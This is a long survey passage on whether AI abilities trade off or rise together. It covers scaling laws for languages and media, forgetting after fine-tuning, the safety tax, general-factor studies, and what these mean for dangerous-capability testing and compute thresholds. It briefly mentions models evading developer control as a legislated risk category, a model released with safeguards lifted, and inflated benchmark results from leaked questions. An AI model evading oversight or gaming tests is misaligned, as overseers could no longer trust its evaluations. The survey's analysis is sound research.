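Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether adding English harms a model's performance in other languages, or whether the harm comes from having less text in those languages. When they increased the share of English within a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, the loss on other languages began to rise once English passed about 40 per cent. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English to that, English could reach 60 per cent without harming performance in them, which showed that the earlier harm came from removing the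 other languages' text.

A mathematical result also suggests that the curse can be mild. A model represents a word's meaning as an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together. In *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked how long the list must be for every language to have the same pattern of similarities and for every word to be closer to its translations than to any word with another meaning. They attach a short language tag to a shared representation of each concept, so "dog" and "Hund" differ only in the tag. The tag's length grows with the logarithm of the number of languages, and 30 extra numbers are enough for 7,000. The proof shows that such an arrangement exists, but not that training will find it, and it leaves out the grammar and vocabulary that a model must also store.

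### Adding pictures and sound

Text, images and speech have less in common than two languages do, so they might interfere more. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech, computer code and descriptions of molecules. For a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds, *i* and *j*, they proposed

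loss(*i* and *j*) = ½ [loss(*i*) + loss(*j*)] − *C* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β.

The bracket contains the losses of two separate models, each with *N* parameters and trained on one of the two kinds of data. *C* is the most that the two kinds can reduce the loss by helping each other. The last two terms are the loss added by competition between them, which shrinks as *N* and the total number of tokens *D* increase. If *C* is 0.2 and the competition terms add up to 0.3, the combined model's loss is 0.1 higher than the separate models' average. If increasing *N* and *D* reduces the sum of those terms to 0.15, the combined model's loss is 0.05 lower than that average.

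For speech and text, the formula predicted that the crossover that needed the least compute would be at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a combined model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than the separate models on average. This was a demanding comparison because the two separate models had twice as many parameters between them. But the researchers tested only this pair at that size, and an average can hide a loss in either speech or text.

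Later experiments found several causes for the apparent conflict between learning text and learning images. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models on 520 billion text tokens, with or without a similar amount of visual data. Adding video didn't make a model worse at predicting ordinary web text, but adding captioned images did. The researchers therefore attribute the decline to the captions, which differ from ordinary prose, rather than to the images. They found a second cause in the design of dense networks. Giving text and images separate components in each layer improved performance on both, and a mixture of experts improved it further. On text less like the training data, though, all the models trained with visual data did slightly worse than the text-only model.

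How much training on images harms a model's text ability depends on whether the developer holds the amount of text or the total computation fixed. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave every model 250 billion text tokens and varied the amount of image data. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks stayed about the same, and the models trained on images were better at spatial problems written entirely in words. The researchers estimate that matching a text-only model's loss takes 4.7 per cent more total computation when there is one image token for every ten text tokens, and 16.9 per cent more when there are three. Adding the images without removing any text already increases computation by more than this, by 10 and 30 per cent respectively, so text ability need not suffer. It does suffer if the images take up part of a fixed computing budget.

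*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports larger trade-offs from 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models. When one medium makes up a tenth of the training data, a model handles it as if it had only about 66 per cent of its parameters for text, 47 per cent for images and 19 per cent for audio. Text and images also made each other's data less useful. Adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens had the same effect on the model's handling of text as removing about 51 billion of the text tokens. Text interfered only with generating images, however, and helped the model to understand them.

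In Khandelwal and colleagues' formula, a model loses the same share of its parameters at every size, but this does less harm in a larger model because each parameter matters less. With their estimates for text and images, the harm approaches zero as models grow but never becomes a benefit, whereas the 2023 formula allows for one. Their largest model in these experiments had 8.3 billion parameters, so the results can't show which formula is more accurate. Some of the harm may also come from the design, since their experts, unlike those of Tong and colleagues, didn't specialise by medium.

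A model can also fail to combine media because it was never trained on them together. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026), Ma and Narayanan trained small networks on pictures and recordings of digits. In one task, the network had to add a pictured digit to a spoken one and give the last digit of the sum. Extra unpaired pictures or recordings never helped. The network stayed at chance until it had at least about 2,900 examples containing both, repeated often enough. Someone who tested it before then might have concluded that sight and hearing conflict, when the network only lacked paired data.

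### What fine-tuning makes a model forget

Models usually learn languages and media together in the main training. Fine-tuning comes afterwards, often without the earlier data, so it risks overwriting what the model learned before, the kind of loss McCloskey and Cohen found in 1989. Average scores can hide this, because a model that loses ten correct answers out of a hundred and gains ten others keeps the same score.

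In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon (2025) counted the questions a model answered correctly before further training and wrongly afterwards, and those that changed from wrong to right. Turning a basic text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic. Continued training on text from one field caused moderate forgetting and smaller gains.

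How much a model forgets depends heavily on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used both methods to teach a 3-billion-parameter language model mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and to teach a robot-control model to pick up a can. They then tested unrelated abilities, such as programming and general knowledge for the language model. With reinforcement learning, those scores hardly changed as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning, models that reached similar skill lost much more of their earlier abilities.

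Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model's answers from the ones it used to give. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, one form of which is

Σ *p*(*y*) ln [*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)],

where *q*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* before fine-tuning and *p*(*y*) is its probability afterwards. They examined the idea in a small network that looked at handwritten digits and could name any even digit for an even one, and any odd digit for an odd one. Suppose that, for some picture of an even digit, the probabilities are as follows.

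| Answer | Before fine-tuning | Smallest change that is always right | After imitating the answer "4" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Any odd digit | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

Both trained networks always answer correctly, but the one trained by imitation has changed much more. Reinforcement learning tends to produce a smaller change because it makes the correct answers the network already gives more likely. In the digit experiment, the size of the change on the new task, measured by KL divergence, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about recognising clothes. In the language models, it accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

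The best evidence for this explanation is that imitation can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning when it uses different examples. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the digit labels that required the smallest possible change, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When they had a network imitate answers from one trained by reinforcement learning, it forgot roughly as much as that network had. The networks were the same size and learned the new task equally well, so the differences in forgetting came from the choice of examples and method rather than from limited capacity.

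Reinforcement learning doesn't prevent forgetting altogether. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues taught vision-language models a series of reasoning tasks and found that standard reinforcement learning still caused serious forgetting. Many versions of the method penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, but only on questions from the current task, so it can drift on older tasks without penalty. Luo and colleagues propose a penalty that protects behaviour on earlier tasks without storing their data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also proposes a way to limit drift on old questions, but it trains the model by imitation.

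Shenfeld and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which larger models with more initial training forgot less, although they still call forgetting a persistent obstacle.

### Whether mathematics training spreads

Developers often train models on mathematics because a program can check the answers. If reasoning is a shared skill, this should help with other subjects too. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics on other reasoning tasks, such as science questions and programming, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation. Only some of the models had carried their gains over to other fields. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, models transferred more to related tasks after reinforcement learning than after imitation, which fits their results on forgetting. Mathematics itself therefore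 can't be why some models fail to transfer.

Reasoning models are often weak at following instructions. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), researchers trained several models on mathematics problems by imitation and by reinforcement learning. Both methods improved the models' reasoning but not their ability to follow instructions, and the paper concludes that intelligence often comes "at the expense of obedience".

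That conclusion goes too far if it means that every model must make this choice. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that the same model can follow instructions less well when it reasons before answering than when it answers directly. The tests used simple requirements, such as writing at least 400 words. Since the parameters don't change between the two attempts, the model must still have the ability it fails to use. One proposed remedy is a separate program to determine when reasoning is worthwhile. This changes how the model is used, so the model could keep both abilities as long as no single request needed them together.

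Some requests require both reasoning and following instructions. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether open models follow instructions about their reasoning, such as which language to use or how long it should be. Even the best model complied less than a quarter of the time, and compliance fell further on harder problems. The models' abilities are uneven, but this may not reflect a trade-off with reasoning. If developers reward only the final answer, a model has no examples that teach it to control the steps before it. The researchers tried to supply such examples by fine-tuning on synthetic reasoning that follows instructions.

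### Safety training and reasoning

Many developers train models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. This training and training for other abilities can each weaken the effects of the other. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied models that were trained first to reason and then to behave safely. The reasoning training made them better at solving problems but less safe. The safety training then made them safe again but removed some of their reasoning ability.

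*SAVeR²* (2026) defines this safety tax as any drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training. The tax therefore measures the effect of one training procedure on one model. It shows a strict trade-off only if no other procedure could have produced an equally safe model of the same size that reasoned as well as the original.

Other procedures do reduce forgetting. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which training on human preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models, which usually means averaging their parameters, was the most effective remedy in that study. According to the survey, a slight loss of ability remained after this and other remedies. Merging may not work everywhere, since Harmon found that it didn't reliably reduce forgetting.

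*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes further attempts to reduce the safety tax. In one study, safety examples with shorter reasoning led to a better balance between safety and reasoning. Another method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning and trains the rest for safety. This leaves fewer parameters for safety, so it makes sense only if the tax comes from overwriting parameters that reasoning needs, not from having too few parameters for both. *SAVeR²*, from November 2026, uses reinforcement learning on examples of moderate difficulty, with rewards that a program can check. Researchers were still working on the problem then, which suggests that nobody had a complete solution.

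The evidence so far suggests that training for one ability weakens others more because of poor methods and missing data than because of limited capacity. A model fine-tuned on either mathematics or refusals gets no practice at the other, so the training could overwrite that other ability even in a model with room for both. But no study cited here compares these losses across a wide range of model sizes, so limited capacity may still play some part.

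The conflict between helpfulness and safety would remain in a model of any size. A nurse and a poisoner might both ask which medicines are dangerous together, and no answer is right for both. The model can trade helpfulness for safety by refusing more often, but it can improve both only with more information about who is asking. Because this conflict comes from ambiguous requests, it is no reason to expect a safe model to be worse at algebra.

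### Specialists against generalists

Hoel predicted that specialists would beat a general mind at every task because they could give up everything else. Longpre and colleagues ran a small-scale test that partly supports this. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on a single language, some from scratch and others from a multilingual start. At that size, the models that started out multilingual did better at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, and the researchers don't know why.

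Protein design is a harder test for a general model, because biologists have long used specialised models for it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a general model from OpenAI excelled at running protein-design workflows and at reproducing published AI tools for biology. Skill at operating such tools doesn't show that a general model can replace them.

Even so, the result weakens Hoel's prediction in practice. A generalist that can choose, run and sometimes rebuild specialists can do the whole job, even though a specialist may be better at one step.

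Any advantage that specialist models still have in biology may come largely from data. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a model trained on protein sequences together with information about their evolution and function. Larger versions trained on more data did predictably better on protein benchmarks. A general model trained mostly on ordinary text has seen much less of this data. Researchers would have to train a general model of the same size on the same protein data and compare the two to find out whether the specialist also gained from leaving out unrelated subjects such as history and poetry.

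Specialist programs probably still lead in chess and Go, where they have long been far stronger than any person. A chess engine can examine millions of positions a second, while a language model playing without an engine has to work through possible moves in words. The gap comes mainly from the engine's search method, which is fast and exact but useful for little else. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but with a separately trained network for each. A general model that can run programs could consult an engine and play as well as the specialist without giving up any other ability, though each move would take a little longer.

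## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

Newer and larger AI models tend to score higher than their predecessors on mathematics, programming, science and reading alike. If gains in one ability usually came at the expense of another, each new model should score higher on some tests and lower on others. Some researchers conclude that a general factor drives most AI progress, so whatever makes a model better at one thing makes it better at nearly everything. Others think AI systems are so uneven, and so unlike people, that no single scale can rank them.

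### The case for strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against a single scale of intelligence. They build on Susan Schneider's idea of a savant system, which far exceeds people at some tasks and falls well below them at others. Schneider classes chatbots as savants because they outdo people in many ways but have struggled with tasks as simple as counting. She warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard.

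Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument has five steps.

1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The more kinds of goal and environment it covers, the more general it is.
2. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
3. Nobody has a non-arbitrary way to list them all and decide how much each should count. One scoring scheme might give a system 3.56, and an equally reasonable scheme might give it a very different score.
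4. So any single number for a system's overall intelligence is arbitrary.
5. AI systems differ from people in their design, their surroundings and the source of their goals, so their strengths and weaknesses will probably combine in ways that seem strange to us.

On this view, we should expect AI systems to make mistakes that look absurd. An image classifier that works under a huge range of conditions may still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, and critics cite such errors as proof that it understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people are intelligent even though they fall for optical illusions. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a model has the broad abilities that people with such scores tend to have.

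The argument is that AI abilities are uneven, and none of its steps implies that a gain in one ability requires a loss in another. A system could improve at every task each year and remain strange. The lack of a correct weighting matters only when each of two systems is better at something, because a system that is better at every task ranks higher under any weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as machines have a different architecture, but a strange mind could still be better than a human one at everything.

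They also say that a single scale loses more information when abilities correlate more weakly, and they cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human skills correlate poorly. People are not a good example of weakly correlated abilities, since John Carroll found positive correlations in more than 400 studies, though many were moderate. Researchers can measure how strongly the abilities of AI systems correlate.

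### How to extract a general factor

Suppose four models take a mathematics test and a programming test.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Average | Mathematics minus average | Programming minus average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 50 | −10 | +10 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 50 | +10 | −10 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The two sets of scores correlate at 0.8. Principal component analysis, a common way to find a general factor, computes the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. Researchers usually rescale the tests first so that they all vary equally, which these two already do. Here the best weights are equal, so the factor amounts to the average. Each test has a variance of 500, for a total of 1,000. The averages account for 900 of this, or 90 per cent, and the differences in the last two columns account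 for the other 100.

If there are *k* tests and every pair correlates at *r*, the factor's share is

[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*.

Two unrelated tests would therefore still give a "general factor" that accounts for 50 per cent of the variation, and five unrelated tests would give one that accounts for 20 per cent. A high percentage from a few tests is weaker evidence of a general factor than the same percentage from a hundred.

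Subtracting the average always puts one score below zero if it puts the other above, so the last two columns are mirror images of each other. This makes Model B look as if it gave up mathematics for programming, but the table can't show whether B would be better at mathematics if it had learned less programming.

### What the studies found

Early studies of language models found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling, which is the basic skill of predicting text. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. On 12 tests, it found one general factor, which accounted for about 66 per cent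 of the variation, and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the different results to studies not meeting the method's requirements, such as having a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities.

In 2024, Ruan and colleagues reduced the scores on standard benchmarks (widely used tests for AI) to a few components and used these to predict how models would do at other tasks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied the same method to 4,395 models and 19 varied tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The largest component always accounted for at least 73 per cent of the variation.

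More recent studies have also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single dominant factor across 156 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a larger one, but had complete scores for only 19 models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 scores from 84 models on 133 benchmarks. More than three-quarters of the possible scores were missing, so they measured the factor's share only in small, complete parts of the table.

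| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | At least 73% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78–90% |

The studies used different methods, and the highest figures come from small tables. Still, all the figures are well above the 40 per cent or so that Carroll found in people.

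Zeng and Papailiopoulos also hid some of the scores and tried to predict them from the others. Using a model's results on five well-chosen benchmarks, they could predict the rest of its scores with a median error of 3.93 points. That is accurate enough to rank most models, but half of the errors were larger, and the method would miss an unexpected failure on one benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos similarly note that running a benchmark can still reveal where a model fails.

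### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Individual benchmarks are useful only for a while, because the best models eventually get nearly everything right. The index gets around this by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). A model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve such as

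1 / [1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))],

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. If *s* is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and one 20 points above it should score 88 per cent. Two models can therefore be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

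The index assumes a single dimension, so it can't prove that one exists. But its predictions would often be far off if abilities were mostly unrelated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the predictions match the real scores very well. Epoch AI has also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. So a programming test predicts a model's rank in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics test does.

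The index's units still aren't meaningful, because modelling assumptions set the size of the steps. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

A scale that works for AI models may also fail once people are included. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of difficulty fits both groups. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can therefore be right that AI is strange compared with people, even if one number describes most of the differences among AI models.

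### The second dimension

After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a smaller second dimension in its 2025 data. Models high on this dimension were relatively good at agentic tasks, which a model carries out in many steps on its own, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. Epoch AI nicknamed the dimension "Claudiness" because the five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

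The method would produce something like this apparent trade-off between acting and calculating even if there were no real one. When every test counts positively towards the first component, every later component has to count some tests positively and others negatively, just as the leftovers in the four-model example had to be mirror images. A high position on the second dimension means only that a model is worse at mathematics than its general level would suggest, and it may still be better at mathematics than an older model. The second dimension was also only borderline significant, and the first component accounted for only about half of the variation in this analysis, so much of what remained was probably noise.

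If there were a trade-off between agentic skill and mathematics within models, the two should fall on opposite sides of a factor in other data too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found a second factor with several Claude models near the top, but theirs had web search by agents, one kind of agentic task, on the same side as competition mathematics, and coding and long documents on the other. Differences in what each company chose to work on would explain this more easily than a fixed conflict between the two abilities.

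Krakauer removed the general factor from AI models' scores on five benchmarks and found that the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, with seven of them negative. He concludes that beneath the general factor, a gain in one ability "comes at the expense of another". But his factor gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. Five numbers that always add up to zero and vary equally have correlations that average −0.25, whatever the benchmarks measure. The average of −0.24 is therefore no evidence of a trade-off.

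Some pairs of abilities were more closely related than others, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, or school arithmetic and programming. But even the most weakly related pair, school arithmetic and graduate-level science, correlated at +0.47 when Krakauer adjusted for release dates and did not remove the general factor.

Krakauer also reports that the general factor is weakening. It accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 per cent among seven released in the following six months. He attributes the decline to companies adopting different designs and specialising. With seven models in each group, though, one unusual model can change the result a great deal. Some of the tests were also becoming too easy to separate the best models, which would weaken the correlations even if no company specialised.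 No second factor in his data was statistically significant.

### Why scores might rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, every ability needs separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. The scores would look much the same in both worlds.

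Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The large sums that companies spend on specialised training tasks are better evidence, although such training might also improve other abilities. Developers in a contingent world would still face a trade-off, since money spent on programming tasks can't also pay for vision data. But that trade-off comes from the developer's budget rather than the model itself, and developers have kept raising their budgets.

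#### Release date and size

Newer models have more parameters, more data and better training methods. When Krakauer adjusted each score for the model's release date, the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations stayed positive. So general progress over time explains some of the factor, but models released around the same time still differ in overall ability.

Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters instead, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The correlations for a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative. If size alone explained the correlations, the average would have fallen to about zero.

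Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. In his standard analysis, one factor made up 72 per cent of the variation that all the factors explained together. In his preferred analysis, which included size and allowed for S-shaped scores, this split into three factors with 41, 36 and 14 per cent. However, the split was almost the same (41, 37 and 14 per cent) in an analysis that allowed for S-shaped scores but left out size. The single factor therefore seems to have broken up because he rescaled the scores, not because he accounted for size. The model also lets the factors correlate, so they may not be three independent abilities.

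Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of a model's budget. Training a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 15 times as much computation as training one of the same size on 1 trillion, but Kearns's adjustment treats the two as equal.

#### Shared training data and practice

Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text. This overlap can't create a general factor by itself, because a factor describes differences between models, and what they all share equally produces none. But some developers train their models more for particular kinds of test, which could create a factor or hide one.

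In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this by giving 61 models the same practice before each of 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning them all on the same training questions. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank all the models identically and 0 if they agree no more than chance. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks typically agreed on which of two models was better about 76 per cent of the time before the fine-tuning and about 88 per cent after it. After the fine-tuning, the largest component accounted for 86 per cent of the variation, or 93 per cent within one family of models.

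Giving the models equal practice strengthened the general factor, whereas it should have weakened the factor if unequal practice had created it. This suggests that much of the unevenness between models came from how well each had prepared for each test, which supports the view that weak abilities are often just untrained.

But Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all. A copy trained for mathematics never had to keep its skill at reading comprehension, so the experiment couldn't detect interference between the two skills. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and this 200-fold difference in size alone could make the same models score higher on every test.

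Practice can also make a model seem to reason better than it does. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared a basic mathematics model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions scored 27 percentage points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then gave all the models a short round of reinforcement learning, using one question with its answer and many without, and the gap nearly vanished. A few models kept their lead, including one trained on a stronger model's answers. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. The extra training might also have taught the basic model some of the same reasoning, so the result doesn't fully separate familiarity from reasoning ability.

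#### Leaked test questions

A model may have seen the test questions and their answers during training. Reddy M and Karmakar (*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, 2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, and found 13.8 per cent of them online together with the answer. On a separate set of 100 questions, the average accuracy of six models fell by 7 percentage points when they described the key terms indirectly instead of naming them. GPT-4o's accuracy didn't fall, while two other models lost about 15 points. Indirect wording may also make a question harder, so leaks may not explain the whole drop.

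Leaks on this scale could distort a close comparison, but they are unlikely to explain the general factor. If a model would otherwise get 60 per cent of the leaked questions right, memorising all of them would raise its total score by only about 5.5 points. There could be more leaks, because the search didn't cover all the training data. Reddy M and Karmakar also report signs of memorisation for 72.5 per cent of the questions, but in many of these cases a model had correctly filled in one missing word, which a good reader can often do without having seen the question.

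#### Equal computing budgets

The best test for trade-offs would compare models that used the same amount of computation and differed only in design or data mixture. None of these factor studies did that, and large differences in computation can hide trade-offs between abilities. The general factor is therefore good evidence that abilities can rise together as computation grows, but weak evidence about how they relate when computation is fixed.

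Experiments with fixed budgets find some trade-offs between abilities. When Roberts and colleagues held computation constant, for example, factual recall and programming did best at different model sizes. A customer comparing this year's models with last year's may not notice this, because the newer models have usually had more resources for both abilities.

### Where leading models are still uneven

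Even with a strong general factor, AI systems can have large gaps, especially in abilities that few benchmarks cover. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scored models on ten groups of abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what it learns from new experience. GPT-4 had also scored zero for memory storage, so GPT-5's gains in mathematics hadn't lowered its score there.

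Memory lags behind mathematical ability in language models because a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it retains nothing from a conversation unless another program saves notes for it. That design may reflect a trade-off, since a model that kept updating its parameters could overwrite what it already knew, but the trade-off would be between new learning and old rather than between memory and mathematics.

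A model's score also depends on what it does when it is unsure, because it can either guess or decline to answer.

Guessing does involve a trade-off. Suppose a model is sure of 60 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance on each of the others. If it guesses, it can expect 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If it declines whenever it is unsure, it gets 60 right and none wrong. With the same knowledge, it can't get the extra right answers without risking wrong ones. But whether to guess is a choice about how to use an ability, and developers can change that choice through training. A model that knows more, or is better at recognising what it doesn't know, can get more answers right and fewer wrong.

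## What this means for testing dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system has a skill that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, such as knowing how to make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Google DeepMind explains in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that it typically uses these tests to argue that a model lacks the skill a criminal would need, and so doesn't need protections against that kind of misuse. How many tests a developer has to run, and on which models, depends on whether dangerous skills improve along with a model's other skills.

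### What each view implies

If abilities rise together, testers can use a model's general score to judge whether it is close to having dangerous capabilities. They can also use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a developer knows roughly before training starts. Testers could then concentrate on the few models that rank highest on these measures. But developers would also have to expect dangerous skills they never trained for. For example, a company with no interest in hacking could still end up with a model that is good at it.

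If abilities trade off or develop separately, a general score is much less useful for predicting danger. A model that is mediocre overall could still be dangerous in one field. With a strict trade-off, the most dangerous model of a given size would be a specialist that was weak at everything else. Each dangerous capability would need its own test, because a low score in biology wouldn't show that a model was harmless in cybersecurity.

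Real language models have a strong general factor and some large gaps. A general score would therefore be useful for deciding which models to test first, but it would be a bad reason to skip a test.

### Compute thresholds and separate tests

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training compute exceeded 10²⁵ operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Under the Act's reasoning, compute is one approximation for ability, and thresholds should be "strong predictors of generality" (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 111*).

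The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act allows for both errors. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the developer of a model above the threshold can contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission also acknowledges that a model below the threshold may pose a systemic risk because of its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

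*California SB 53* (2025) sets a compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It lists three kinds of catastrophic risk: a model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Developers above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess these risks, but they set their own thresholds for when a capability becomes dangerous.

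Developers test for the dangers separately. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for chemical and biological risks separately from the model's ability to act autonomously. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American company Reflection gave Beam, its first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and change), separate ratings for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. Anthropic also released a later model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners get Claude Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted.

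Using compute thresholds to identify risky models only works if abilities rise together closely enough, while the separate tests are based on the assumption that different dangers can develop at different rates. These assumptions are compatible if compute only determines which models to examine, but a model below the threshold could then have a dangerous ability that goes undetected because nobody examines it.

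Beam shows how this could happen. It has 23.4 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in its main training run. At 6 operations per active parameter per token, that run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Both laws also count later training, which would raise the figure.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date as training methods improve, because developers can now get the same general ability from a much smaller model. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year. California's legislators wrote in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future.

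### How closely dangerous skills follow general ones

The most direct evidence comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. They used 12 ordinary benchmarks to calculate a general ability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared these with the models' scores on a test of hazardous knowledge. That test, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), has 4,157 multiple-choice questions written by experts. The questions cover material close to what an attacker would need but leave out the sensitive information.

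| Field | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Ren and colleagues print these figures as negative numbers, because they counted a model as safer the less it knew.

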